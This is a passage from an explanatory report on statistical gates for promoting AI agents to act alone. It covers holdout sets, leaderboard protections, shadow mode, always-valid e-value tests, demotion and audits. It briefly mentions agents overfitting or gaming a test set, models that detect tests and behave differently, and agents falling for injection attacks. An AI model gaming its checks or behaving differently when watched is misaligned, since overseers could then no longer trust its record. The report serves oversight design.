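The other 21 gated searches used different stopping rules and kinds of feedback, and none certified a strategy. In total, 36 of the 37 gated searches reported no discovery, while all 16 ungated searches reported a strategy. The one certified strategy had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

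The gate made the system decline to recommend the strategies the searches found, without helping the searches find better ones. The held-out data gave no strong evidence that this was wrong, since the confidence interval of every selected strategy in the study included zero. But those intervals typically extended about 0.9 in each direction, so they could rule out only large effects. The strategies based on company accounts may have been good ones that the gate rejected. Gençay didn't plant a strategy with a known edge, so the study can't show how often the gate rejects good strategies. The 37 searches also amount to fewer than 37 independent tests, because repeated runs often chose the same strategy.

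The mark also doesn't limit false passes to 5%. It is an estimate of the average best score from luck alone, and the best of 100 independent strategies with no skill would exceed that average in about 43% of searches. The much lower pass rate in the study is probably due to overlap among the candidates and real differences between them, both of which make this mark stricter.

One version of the moving mark saved money by stopping the search when the mark had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. All three searches that used it ended after 8 or 9 trials, cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80, and certified nothing, like most of the full searches. Another version had an adjustable budget that shrank with each trial and grew with each certified improvement, and it never stopped early. Testing whether early stopping would miss a strategy that takes fifty trials to find would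 also require a known edge.

Awkwardly, the mark can fall during a search if the recorded scores become less spread out, because the formula depends on their spread as well as their number. For example, 100 trials with a standard deviation of 0.48 give a mark of 1.21. If the ledger grows to 200 trials and the standard deviation falls to 0.40, the mark drops to 1.11, even though the search has had twice as many chances to produce a high score by luck.

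Gençay proposes two remedies. One is a minimum variance, fixed before the search. He set it at 0.12, based on eight earlier searches, which keeps the pass mark at 0.88 or more after 100 trials. This minimum affected only 5 of the 37 gated searches, and a much higher one left the count of 36 unchanged. The other remedy is a pass mark that can rise but never fall. This is stricter, because a high mark caused by a few unusual early scores stays in place for the rest of the search.

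For a precision gate, the binomial standard error is a natural minimum for the spread, since independent scores can't consistently vary less than they would by chance alone. The exact test with Bonferroni sets a mark that depends only on the number of trials and the number of flags, so for a given number of flags, another trial can never lower the mark.

### Which correction suits which gate

| Gate | Correction | Main condition |
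|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed before anyone scores it | Exact binomial test at 5% | Independent cases |
| Best of a list of rules written without access to the test cases | Exact binomial test at 5% divided by the number of trials | A complete count of trials |
| One rule with several cut-offs | Exact tests in a fixed order, stopping at the first failure | An order chosen before scoring |
| Best of many overlapping rules with plenty of flags | White's or Hansen's resampling test | Many time blocks and enough false flags to measure the noise |
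| Several rules from one overlapping list | Romano and Wolf's stepwise test | The same conditions as White's test |
| Trading strategies, or other scores based on average returns | Deflated Sharpe ratio | The number and spread of all trials |
| Large batches of rules, where a few mistakes are tolerable | Benjamini–Hochberg procedure | p-values that already allow for each rule's own search |
| Any gate that also needs a realistic forecast of precision | Shrinkage towards the average | Comparable candidates, including the failures |
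| A search that should stop when nothing is likely to pass | Moving mark with a minimum spread, or one that never falls | A final check after the search |
| A rule revised in response to individual errors | None of these; test the finished rule on new cases | Cases that played no part in the search |

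## Keeping a final test set and limiting its use

A final test set, or holdout, is data that played no part in the search for a rule. It can provide a fair test even if the agent has read every error in its backtest. When the search ends, someone freezes the winning rule and runs it once on the holdout, and the result determines whether the rule may act alone.

### Why one test is enough

Any luck that helped a rule win on the search data doesn't carry over to messages that had no influence on its selection. The rule's score on the final set is therefore an ordinary measurement of one rule, and interpreting it doesn't require knowing how many trials the agent ran or how much they overlapped.

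In the running example, 100 rules each have a true precision of 0.90, and the best of them scores 0.949 on average during the search. On 200 newly flagged messages, that rule averages 0.90 and gets the required 190 right only 0.8% of the time. The same is true of the rule that reached 190 by correcting known errors one at a time.

Reusing the final set removes this protection because the set becomes more search data. Suppose 50 searches each produce a winner with a true precision of 0.90, and the company tests each winner on the same final set. Each has a 0.0081 chance of passing. If their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0081)^50, or about one third.

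A company that expects to test several winners can divide its accepted 5% risk among them in advance, as it would for a searched list. The table shows how much harder this makes it for a good rule that flags 200 messages in the final set to pass. The pass marks come from the exact binomial test, so even the first row is stricter than the running example's gate.

| Planned tests | False flags allowed in 200 | Chance that a rule with a true precision of 0.98 passes |
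|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 63% |
| 10 | 2 | 24% |
| 50 | 1 | 9% |

### A final set that opens once

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading-research system in which a language model proposes strategies and fixed software decides whether they pass.

1. Before the first proposal, the operator fixes the data periods, trading costs, number of trials and pass conditions. Changing any of them starts a new campaign.
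2. The model fills in a fixed form that states when to trade, on what signal, and which of two approved option trades to make. It can't submit code. An earlier version accepted Python programs, which had to run in isolation and could still do things the evaluator hadn't anticipated.
3. The software refuses copies and near-copies before scoring them, such as an old idea with one number changed. A budget of 50 trials therefore buys 50 distinct ideas.
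4. It scores the remaining proposals on discovery data. At most three of those that meet every condition go on to validation, which uses later data.
5. The search then stops. Opening the final data takes a separate instruction, and the software writes a permanent receipt first. If the test crashes after that, the operator can't repeat it.

A strategy has to meet every condition, so a high Sharpe ratio can't make up for too few trades or for losses when costs are higher.

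In one campaign, the model's thirteenth run produced a strategy for options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. On Mondays and Tuesdays, the strategy sold limited insurance against a fall in the fund that day, if the price was high enough.

| Stage | Period | Trades | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | January 2024 – August 2025 | 221 | 2.94 |
| Validation | August 2025 – February 2026 | 43 | 3.34 |
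| Final test | February – August 2026 | 72 | 0.26 |

Zhang rejected the strategy after the final test. It met eight of the nine conditions and still made a small profit, but its average profit per trade had fallen by about 90%, and it lost money in one half of the period.

The final test doesn't prove that the strategy was worthless. If the Sharpe ratios are annualized, each of the two half-year figures has a standard error of about 1.4, so the fall from 3.34 to 0.26 is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference. A gate can reject the strategy without that proof, because passing requires evidence that the strategy works.

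Most of the roughly two dozen campaigns ended in rejection. Two findings met the standards Zhang had set for them in advance, and he presents both as research results, not as strategies ready to trade.

### Faults that the stages missed

Zhang also lists errors that got past the conditions at first, and the change that each one led to.

| Fault | What happened | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A market trend looked like skill | An overnight strategy on S&P 500 options passed validation with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its profit came from the index's own movement | Subtract the profit that the market's movement explains |
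| The discovery period favoured one direction | Of 232 daily trading rules, four passed discovery; some bought after a 20-day rise and others after a 20-day fall | Test each condition together with its opposite |
| Nobody had measured the costs | Zhang used up one final set before checking the trading costs he had assumed | Measure costs before opening the final set |
| Leakage | The only pass among 138 hypotheses about bitcoin contracts relied on trading volume from the period it was predicting | Don't count such results as evidence |
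| The frozen strategy was missing | The QQQ strategy's specification was in a temporary folder and had disappeared by the time of the final test | Store it with the trial ledger |

Zhang reconstructed the missing specification and confirmed that it reproduced the discovery Sharpe ratio to six decimal places before he opened the final data.

Untouched data wouldn't necessarily expose the first four faults. If the market also rises during the final period, a strategy that merely follows it will pass again. Similarly, if email rules for "invoices sent in the morning" and "invoices sent in the afternoon" both have a precision of 0.97, the time of day adds nothing, however often the result repeats.

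In another campaign, Zhang did not open the final test set because every candidate had already lost money in validation, so the data remained unseen for later use. After the QQQ test, he marked the final period as used for that strategy, but anyone who reads the result before designing another strategy also knows something about those months.

### The reusable holdout

Sometimes an agent needs a test result after each version, but there isn't enough new data for a fresh test every time. Dividing the 5% may then not be enough, because each result can influence the next version. The remedy is to limit what each result reveals about the test data.

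Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. The agent has separate training data and knows its score there. For each submission, the software does the following:

1. It compares the average score on the training data with the average on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training score, which the agent already knew.
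3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The threshold is also noisy, so the agent can't work out the exact holdout score by submitting slight variations. It never sees the holdout cases. As long as its training scores are accurate, it learns only that they are accurate. It uses up the budget mostly by overfitting.

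With high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the true value. The number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random labels, where no classifier can be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst used a holdout of 10,000 cases both to choose 500 variables and to test the resulting classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, it stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 variables had a weak real effect, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

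The formal guarantee needs far more data than an email gate will have. Suppose a designer wants 95% confidence that 100 answers are within five points of the truth, with a budget of ten. The holdout would need about 55 million cases under the constants in the proof. Dwork and colleagues note that these constants aren't intended for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings that the proof doesn't cover.

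A threshold of 0.04 is also too wide for a gate at 0.95. If a rule scored 0.95 in training and 0.92 on the holdout, the software would usually return 0.95.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solve a narrower problem, which is to keep the best score on a competition's leaderboard accurate.

1. The software scores a submission on hidden data.
2. If the score beats the best one released so far by more than a fixed step, such as 0.01, the software releases it, rounded to the nearest step.
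3. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again.

The agent can't tell whether a failed submission was slightly better than the previous best or much worse. Because scores run from 0 to 1, a minimum step of 0.01 allows only about 100 improvements, however many submissions the agent makes. This limits how much the agent can learn about the hidden data.

Blum and Hardt prove that the score displayed by the Ladder stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. The possible error grows slowly with the number of submissions k, roughly as the cube root of log k, while on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow as the square root of k. Their guarantee does not cover the other submissions.

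"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" simulates an attacker who submits random guesses to an ordinary leaderboard, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, the combination's score rose quickly as submissions accumulated, although it did no better than chance on new cases. Scores from the paper's own method, the Ladder, had only a small bias. An agent that keeps every condition that raised its score may unintentionally repeat a milder version of this attack.

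They also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, using a version that sets the step from the noise in the scores. The ranking barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate.

The Ladder needs less data than Thresholdout but still too much for most email gates. With 100 submissions and a step of five points, the proof requires about 40,000 cases to keep the error within ten points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. If ten subagents each had their own Ladder, the gate would need about ten times as much data, so they should share one.

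### Answering only pass or fail

A gate can reveal even less by returning only "pass" or "fail". Suppose the search stops at the first pass. By its fifth submission, the agent has received only four fails, so someone could have produced the same five rules without any test data by answering "fail" every time. The rules are therefore not fitted to the final set, even though the agent revised each one after a failure. Dividing the 5% by the planned number of submissions is then enough.

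This no longer works if the agent keeps submitting to the same set after a pass, because the order of passes and failures now carries information. If three of the first nine submissions passed, those passes could have fallen in 84 different places. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, divide the error budget among all such histories. When the agent submits one candidate at a time, submission number t, after p earlier passes, may use a risk of

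α / (t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p))

where α is the total risk and C(t − 1, p) is the number of places where the p passes could have fallen. With a total risk of 5%, a tenth rule submitted after nine failures would need 164 flags with no errors to pass a gate at 0.95. After three passes and six failures, it would need 295.

In their experiment, a language model revised a program that classifies forest types. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight revisions per round, and every round used the same 2,000 test cases. Over 30 runs, keeping the best revision replaced the program about 390 times, and 75 of those replacements brought no improvement on separate data. Sun and colleagues' method made about 96 replacements, all real improvements, and its final programs were about as good.

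Simply dividing the 5% among all 1,600 possible revisions also led to no false replacements, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction for histories was necessary. But this simple division produced only about a third as much improvement. Sun and colleagues give more of the risk to early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem for medical software, where new test data are expensive. Their method also returns only approval or rejection, but when a modification passes, its share of the error budget goes to later tests. The total risk stays within the limit because approving a good modification isn't an error and so uses none of the budget.

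### Error budgets for a continuing stream

A fixed 5% budget would become increasingly restrictive for a company that tests new rules for years. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) contrasts two ways to manage such a budget. Under alpha-spending, each test permanently uses up part of the budget, while under alpha-investing, each success adds to it.

For example, a gate might start with a budget of 0.05 and test each rule at a risk of 0.01. Each failed test subtracts about 0.01 from the budget, and each pass adds 0.05. About five failures in a row would end testing, but a steady supply of good rules could keep it going indefinitely. This method limits a version of the false discovery rate, not the chance of approving at least one bad rule.

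This guarantee may not hold when every rule is tested on the same mail. If a newsletter that many rules wrongly flag didn't go out that month, those rules may all pass together, and each undeserved pass adds to the budget for the next test. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) gives related hypotheses tested on the same data as an example of dependent tests. It offers a stricter version that controls the false discovery rate under such dependence by reducing the reward from the last success according to the total number of tests so far.

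Even this version can't correct for an agent that has fitted a rule to the test set, because the rule's p-value is already too small. In his November study, Gençay claimed no false-discovery guarantee for the adjustable budget, because his trials were dependent.

Alpha-investing therefore suits a gate that tests each rule on mail that arrived after the previous test. Even then, an agent might build up the budget with rules that are certain to pass, then use it on a doubtful one. The company can prevent this by fixing the risk for each test in advance.

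### Objections to holding data back

Bailey and colleagues, who devised the PBO, argue that holdouts tend to be "unreliable and inaccurate" for investment backtests. One reason is that researchers usually know what happened in the market during the holdout period and may have already used the same public data. This is less of a risk with a company's private mail, but its developers may still remember a major attack from the holdout period. Testing on mail that arrives after the rule is frozen avoids this problem.

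They also object that a holdout ignores the number of trials. This criticism is sound when researchers consult the holdout repeatedly, but not when they use it once. With a single use, the number of trials may still affect how likely a winner is to deserve approval, but it doesn't raise the chance that a given bad rule passes.

Bailey and colleagues' objection about small samples is harder to answer. They cite advice against using a holdout with fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. Holding back the latest data also prevents the search from using the cases most similar to future ones. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) can be estimated without a holdout, but it doesn't detect overfitting by an agent that has read the errors.

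Email arrives faster than weekly returns, but narrow rules still take a long time to test. At the rate that ADÉ's median rule flags email in Sublime Security's benchmark, collecting the 59 correct flags, with no errors, that a single rule needs would take 24 days. *MAGNET* notes that a separate test set may be infeasible with small private datasets and recommends acknowledging the risk of overfitting. Acknowledging the risk may be enough for a research report, but a gate should send a rule that lacks a separate test set to a human.

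A final set also ages as attackers change their methods, so a pass doesn't replace continuous testing on live cases.

### Running the final test

The size of the test set depends on how good the rules are likely to be. This table is for one planned test at 5% risk against a standard of 0.95.

| True precision of the rule | Flags needed for at least an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 124 |
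| 0.98 | 234 |
| 0.97 | about 600 |
| 0.96 | about 2,700 |

Collecting 234 flags at the benchmark's rate would take about three months. Labelling that much mail is less work than it sounds, because precision depends only on the messages a rule flags. The company can store the final test mail unlabelled and have reviewers label the messages the winning rule flags once that rule is frozen, so that the agent has no labels to find before then. The reviewers should also get some unflagged messages, so that they can't assume everything they see is suspicious.

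1. Before the search ends, write down the pass mark, the number of submissions allowed and the minimum number of flags. A rule with too few flags goes to a human.
2. Use the newest mail, and leave out campaigns that also appear in the search data.
3. Give control of the set to someone who doesn't develop the agent or benefit when its rules pass. Neither the agent nor its developers should be able to read it.
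4. Store the exact rule, including its cut-offs and any model it calls, and record the test before running it. A crash counts as a submission.
5. Tell the agent and its developers only whether the rule passed. Keep the score and individual errors from them until the set is retired.
6. Replace the set when the planned submissions run out or a rule has passed, unless the error budget allows for later tests. Also replace it if a developer sees individual results or the mail has changed enough that the set no longer represents it.
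7. Add the old set to the search data. The agent can then learn from its errors, and the recent cases aren't lost to the search.

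## Testing the agent on live cases before and after it acts alone

A final test set covers one batch of past cases, and the company needs a new batch after using it. Live cases supply new data every day. They also show whether the agent can handle the real inputs, software and timing of its job, which a historical dataset may not reproduce.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent runs on live cases and the system records its decisions without carrying them out. For example, a quarantine rule marks each message it would have removed, but the message still reaches its recipient. If developers froze the rule before the shadow period began, these messages can't have been used in the search that produced it or included in any language model's training data.

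Testing on live data can expose faults that testing on held-out old data misses. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't; guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 on patients seen between August and December 2020, whose doctors couldn't see the predictions. The model predicted surgery for every kidney in this later group.

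The main cause was that the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They had used those patients to find the fault, so they ran a second silent trial on new patients, where a retrained model reached about 0.91.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to software for robots and similar agents. Of the faults found before activation, tests in an isolated environment caught 60% and shadow mode caught the other 40%. Faults in how the software retried failed actions appeared only under live timing. Another system might have a very different mix of faults.

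A shadow period without alarms can be weak evidence that a monitor works. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic monitor for an AI agent system. On its first live run, a check for repeated boilerplate wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers fixed the check that day, then began a 26-day shadow period, which passed without an alarm. They were right to start counting after the fix, but a monitor that raised a false alarm on 10% of days would still have a 6% chance of raising none in 26 days. The lack of alarms also doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fault.

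A company can also use shadow mode to search for the best rule. If it runs 20 rules in shadow mode and promotes the best, the pass mark has to allow for 20 candidates. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that even in healthcare, silent trials vary widely and have no formal guidance, so a gate designer should write down the trial's length, pass mark and number of candidates before starting.

### Where shadow mode falls short

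Labels may arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main barriers to monitoring. The publication, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. If a payment's outcome can take 60 days to emerge, a two-month shadow period produces its first complete results only as it ends. As with historical data, each case should enter the record only after its full waiting period, even if its label arrives early.

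Reviewers who can see the agent's verdicts may copy them, which hides its mistakes. One NHS study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, avoided this by hiding the AI's output from radiologists. Perelman cites the same concern to explain why Unit21's agent at L2 runs only when an analyst starts it, but an analyst who reads its answer before deciding can still be influenced by it.

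*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) proposes a shadow test in which a person decides each case without seeing the AI's decision, so it can't influence theirs. The score is the share of cases on which they agree, and a system that scores too low goes back for more work. But they can agree and both be wrong, so someone else should settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements.

The hardest limit of shadow mode to overcome is that it can't show how the agent's actions might have changed what happened next. This matters little for a single email, which is malicious or legitimate whatever the rule does, but more for an agent that handles a customer dispute over several messages. If the agent would have offered a refund where the human asked for a receipt, the customer's next message responds to the human, so the rest of the case no longer tests the agent's plan. Shadow mode also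 can't show how attackers will respond once a rule starts to block them.

### How a rolling record rewards luck

After shadow mode, some gates promote an agent based on its recent track record. Suppose a gate, simplified from the AWS design, promotes an agent as soon as it gets at least 48 of its last 50 actions right. An agent with a true success rate of 0.90 has an 11% chance of passing on any given 50 actions. In 1,000 actions there are 20 separate groups of 50, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.112)^20, or about 91%.

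If the window moves forward with every action, a lucky run can start at any action. The chance of at least one pass then reaches 50% after about 130 actions and about 99.9% after 1,000. Even with one candidate, this effectively selects the best moment in that candidate's history.

The actual AWS design is harder to pass by luck because its five-part score must stay high for an entire window. If the simplified gate required 50 passing windows in a row, an agent at 0.90 would qualify in 0.75% of stretches of 99 actions. Over 1,000 actions, it would still have roughly a 30% chance of qualifying at some point. AWS also demotes agents whose scores fall, so a lucky promotion may not last.

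A longer window also helps. With a pass mark of 480 out of 500, the same agent would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing a given window. But a good agent would have to wait for 500 labelled cases, and a decline would take longer to show.

### A test that anyone can check at any time

An always-valid test keeps the risk of a false promotion below a chosen limit, however often someone looks at the result. To test whether an agent's success rate is above 0.95:

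1. Start with the number 1.
2. After each success, multiply it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
4. Promote the agent if the number reaches 20.

Each multiplier compares how likely the result would be if the agent's success rate were 0.99 with how likely it would be if the rate were 0.95. Statisticians call the running number an e-process and its value at any moment an e-value.

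The number behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the agent's true rate is above 0.95. If the rate is exactly 0.95, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives Ville's inequality, which limits such a gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 to at most 1 in 20. The risk of a false promotion therefore stays at or below 5%, even if someone checks the number after every case and stops whenever they like.

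The agent reaches 20 after 73 straight successes, and each failure costs about 39 more.

| Failures | Successes needed | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 73 |
| 1 | 112 | 113 |
| 2 | 151 | 153 |
| 3 | 190 | 193 |

A single test planned in advance would need only 59 straight successes, so the freedom to look at any time costs 14 more. The protection is much better than that of the rolling window:

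| True success rate | Chance of ever being promoted | Average number of cases if promotion is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | About 1 in 2,000 | – |
| 0.95 | Just under 5% | – |
| 0.97 | About 50% | – |
| 0.98 | 100% | About 370 |
| 0.99 | 100% | About 120 |

An agent with a success rate of 0.97 deserves promotion but may never get it, because this test assumes a rate of 0.99. A test that uses 0.98 suits such an agent better, although it needs 97 straight successes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that a weighted average of the numbers from several versions of the test is still valid, so a designer who is unsure which rate to use can combine several. With equal weights on 0.98 and 0.99, the average reaches 20 after 81 straight successes.

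Bhardwaj and colleagues also simulated 8,000 agents whose success rate was exactly at the required standard, each with 500 tasks. Across the six bet sizes they tried, the test wrongly certified at most 4.7% of the agents.

A confidence sequence uses the same idea to give a range for the true rate, recalculated after every case. There is at least a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain the true rate. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that Ville's inequality makes this possible as well. In effect, the range contains every rate that the running test hasn't yet rejected. After 98 successes in 100 cases, one common version gives a range from 0.887 to just under 1. An ordinary 95% interval, valid for only one check of the results, runs from 0.930 to 0.998.

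### What the test assumes

The cases don't have to be fully independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues require that, if the agent doesn't deserve promotion, its chance of success on the next case never exceeds the standard, whatever happened on earlier cases. To show why this condition is needed, they describe an agent that either succeeds on every case or fails on every case, with a 50% chance of each. Its average success rate is 50%, but after one success it is certain to succeed on the rest. A test against a standard of 50% would certify this agent half the time.

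Copies of one phishing email have the same effect, so each attack campaign should again count as one case.

The designer also has to fix the standard, the size of the bets and the threshold before seeing the results they apply to. The bets may change later, but only in response to past cases. The labels must be correct, and the agent must not be able to fill its record with easy cases. Leaving out missing outcomes is safe only when failures are no more likely to go missing than successes. It is more cautious to count missing outcomes as failures.

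The 5% limit applies to one agent. If a company tests ten agents or ten versions and wants to keep the risk of wrongly promoting any of them at 5%, it can raise the threshold from 20 to 200. Each one then needs 129 straight successes.

### Random audits and lost labels

Promotion changes the evidence a company gets. In shadow mode, a payment that the agent would have blocked still goes through, and the bank later learns whether it was fraudulent. After promotion, the agent blocks the payment, so the bank never learns whether it was fraudulent. Similarly, recipients can't report a legitimate message as missing if they never knew it was sent.

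Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they are unhappy, so complaints are a poor measure of precision. People should instead audit a random sample of everything the agent did, whether or not anyone complained. Unit21's highest autonomy level includes this kind of check on the alerts its agent closes. The audited cases can also be used in an always-valid test, as long as the audit doesn't favor suspicious cases.

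Audits work well for quarantined mail because the message still exists. If the agent deletes it, there may be nothing left to check. A company that wants to measure an agent should have it take reversible actions where possible, and save the evidence before any irreversible action.

The bank can release a few blocked payments at random to learn their outcomes. Suppose that in one month the agent would block 1,000 payments, each under $100, and the bank releases 50 of them. If 46 are fraudulent, the agent's estimated precision is 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.98, and the frauds cost less than $4,600. The result applies only to small payments, and the method is unsuitable where one wrong release could do serious harm.

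AWS also inserts artificial cases with known right answers into a small share of live traffic. Scoring these cases doesn't depend on an outcome that the agent might hide, but they may be easier than real ones. Rao and colleagues also note that some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them.

For some actions, even a complete record doesn't show whether the agent was right. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, consider a coding agent that changes a website to increase user engagement. An experiment gives only noisy evidence of whether a change helped. Their method keeps two e-values for each decision, one measuring evidence that it was right and the other evidence that it was wrong. It then combines the e-values into upper and lower limits on the share of good decisions. The method works even if the agent chooses later changes in response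 to earlier results. But if the agent's action removes all evidence about a decision, the e-values stay at 1 and the method can't determine whether the decision was right or wrong.

Promotion also changes which cases people see. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that an agent which passes difficult cases to reviewers gives them an unrepresentative sample. Suppose an agent handles 800 of 1,000 cases with a 97% success rate and sends the other 200 to reviewers. If the reviewers are right on 95% of those, as they were on ordinary cases, the combined success rate is 96.6%. If they are right on only 85% of the harder cases, it is 94.6%. A company that requires 95% should therefore audit the reviewers' decisions too.

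### Demotion and limits on volume

Taking autonomy away requires a separate test, because the promotion test's guarantee covers only whether the number ever reached 20. Bhardwaj and colleagues confirmed that their software kept a certificate valid through 340 consecutive failures after issuing it. That behavior is correct for the promotion test but would be dangerous as a rule for keeping permissions.

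The demotion test uses the reverse bet, that the agent's true success rate is 0.90 rather than 0.95. The score starts at 1. Each audited success multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, each failure multiplies it by 0.10/0.05, and the agent is demoted if the score reaches 20. An agent whose true rate stays at 0.95 or above has at most a 5% chance of ever being demoted. Five failures in a row from the start are enough for demotion. On average, demotion takes about 160 audited cases if the true rate is 0.90 and about 35 if it is 0.80.

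A long good record makes this test slow to detect a decline. After 200 straight successes, the number is so small that the agent would need 20 consecutive failures to reach the threshold. Restarting the test every month fixes this, but each restart adds as much as a 5% risk of demoting a good agent. That may be acceptable when demotion only means that a person approves the agent's actions again. An agent that uses a forbidden tool or falls for an injection attack should lose its autonomy at once, regardless of the test result.

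A limit on volume reduces the damage done before the test reacts. Suppose a rule's precision suddenly falls to 0.80 and reviewers audit five of its matches a day, so the 35 audits take a week. With a limit of 100 quarantined messages a day, the rule removes about 140 legitimate messages in that time. Without the limit, if the rule began to match 5,000 messages a day, it would remove about 7,000 legitimate ones. A rule that suddenly hits its limit should also go to a human, because its behavior has changed since it passed.

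### How bank regulators treat a failing model

Bank regulators have used graded penalties for poor results since the 1990s, under a scheme set out in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The committee sets international standards for banks, including how much capital they need to cover trading losses.

A bank that uses its own risk model has to estimate each day a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. The regulator counts the exceptions, which are days with a larger loss, over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model averages 2.5. The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, set three zones:

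| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 or 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The multiplier applies to the part of the capital requirement that comes from the model, so the worst result raises that part by a third. In the red zone, the regulator may also bar the bank from using the model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates behind these zones, calculated from the binomial distribution assuming independent days. "Coverage" is the share of days on which the loss stays within the model's estimate. This share should be 99%.

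| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that underestimates risk so much that it has twice as many exceptions as it should still falls in the green zone 44% of the time. A stricter limit would catch more of these models, but it would also penalize more models that are accurate. The committee therefore rejected a single pass mark and made the penalty grow with the evidence against the model.

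The same method can set zones for an email rule. If people audit 250 quarantined messages and the standard is a precision of 0.95, the committee's definitions would put the amber zone at 18 to 26 false flags and the red zone at 27 or more. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 would be green 92% of the time, while a rule at 0.90 would be green 5% of the time, amber 58% and red 37%. The company could halve the rule's daily limit and double the audits in the amber zone, and every match would need human approval in the red zone.

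These zones suit rules that already have autonomy. The Basel test treats a model as accurate until exceptions accumulate, while a promotion gate should treat an agent as below the standard until its results show otherwise. Repeated testing also produces errors here, but they fall on good models. An accurate model has a 68% chance of leaving the green zone in at least one of ten separate years. Such errors are easier to tolerate when the penalty is modest than when it is an outright ban.

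Two other Basel rules would transfer well. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing bad results. The bank also has to document and explain every exception. Regaining permission is slow, too. If a trading desk loses the use of its model because the model's daily profits and losses don't match the desk's closely enough, it can't use the model again until the match is close enough and the desk's exceptions have stayed within the limits for 12 months.

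### Expiry dates and new versions

Even an agent with a clean record should have to renew its permission. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy, and repeated testing because an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions change. Zeltser suggests that each grant of autonomy should list an expiry date and the events that reopen the decision. If nobody renews the grant, the agent goes back to human approval. The expiry date protects against rules that everyone has forgotten and rules that match too few messages for audits to reveal a decline.

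No standard sets the right interval. Rao and colleagues list how often to re-evaluate a system, and what should trigger it, as open questions. A fast-changing threat such as phishing justifies a shorter interval than a stable task does, but the interval has to be long enough to collect the evidence for renewal. At 20 audited cases a month, collecting 73 straight successes takes nearly four months.

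A new model, prompt, tool or cut-off should also end the grant, because the old record comes from a different agent. The new version starts its own test at 1. Developers should fix the exact model version where they can, since a supplier's update could otherwise change the agent without anyone at the company noticing.

The old version can keep working while the new one runs in shadow on the same cases. If the two disagree on only 20 of 1,000 messages, people need to label only those 20 to compare the versions. Suppose the new version is right on 15 and the old one on 5. If they were equally good, the new one would do at least this well only 2% of the time. The new version is probably better, but separate evidence is still needed to show that it meets the standard.

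## Checking that a gate works and choosing how strict to make it

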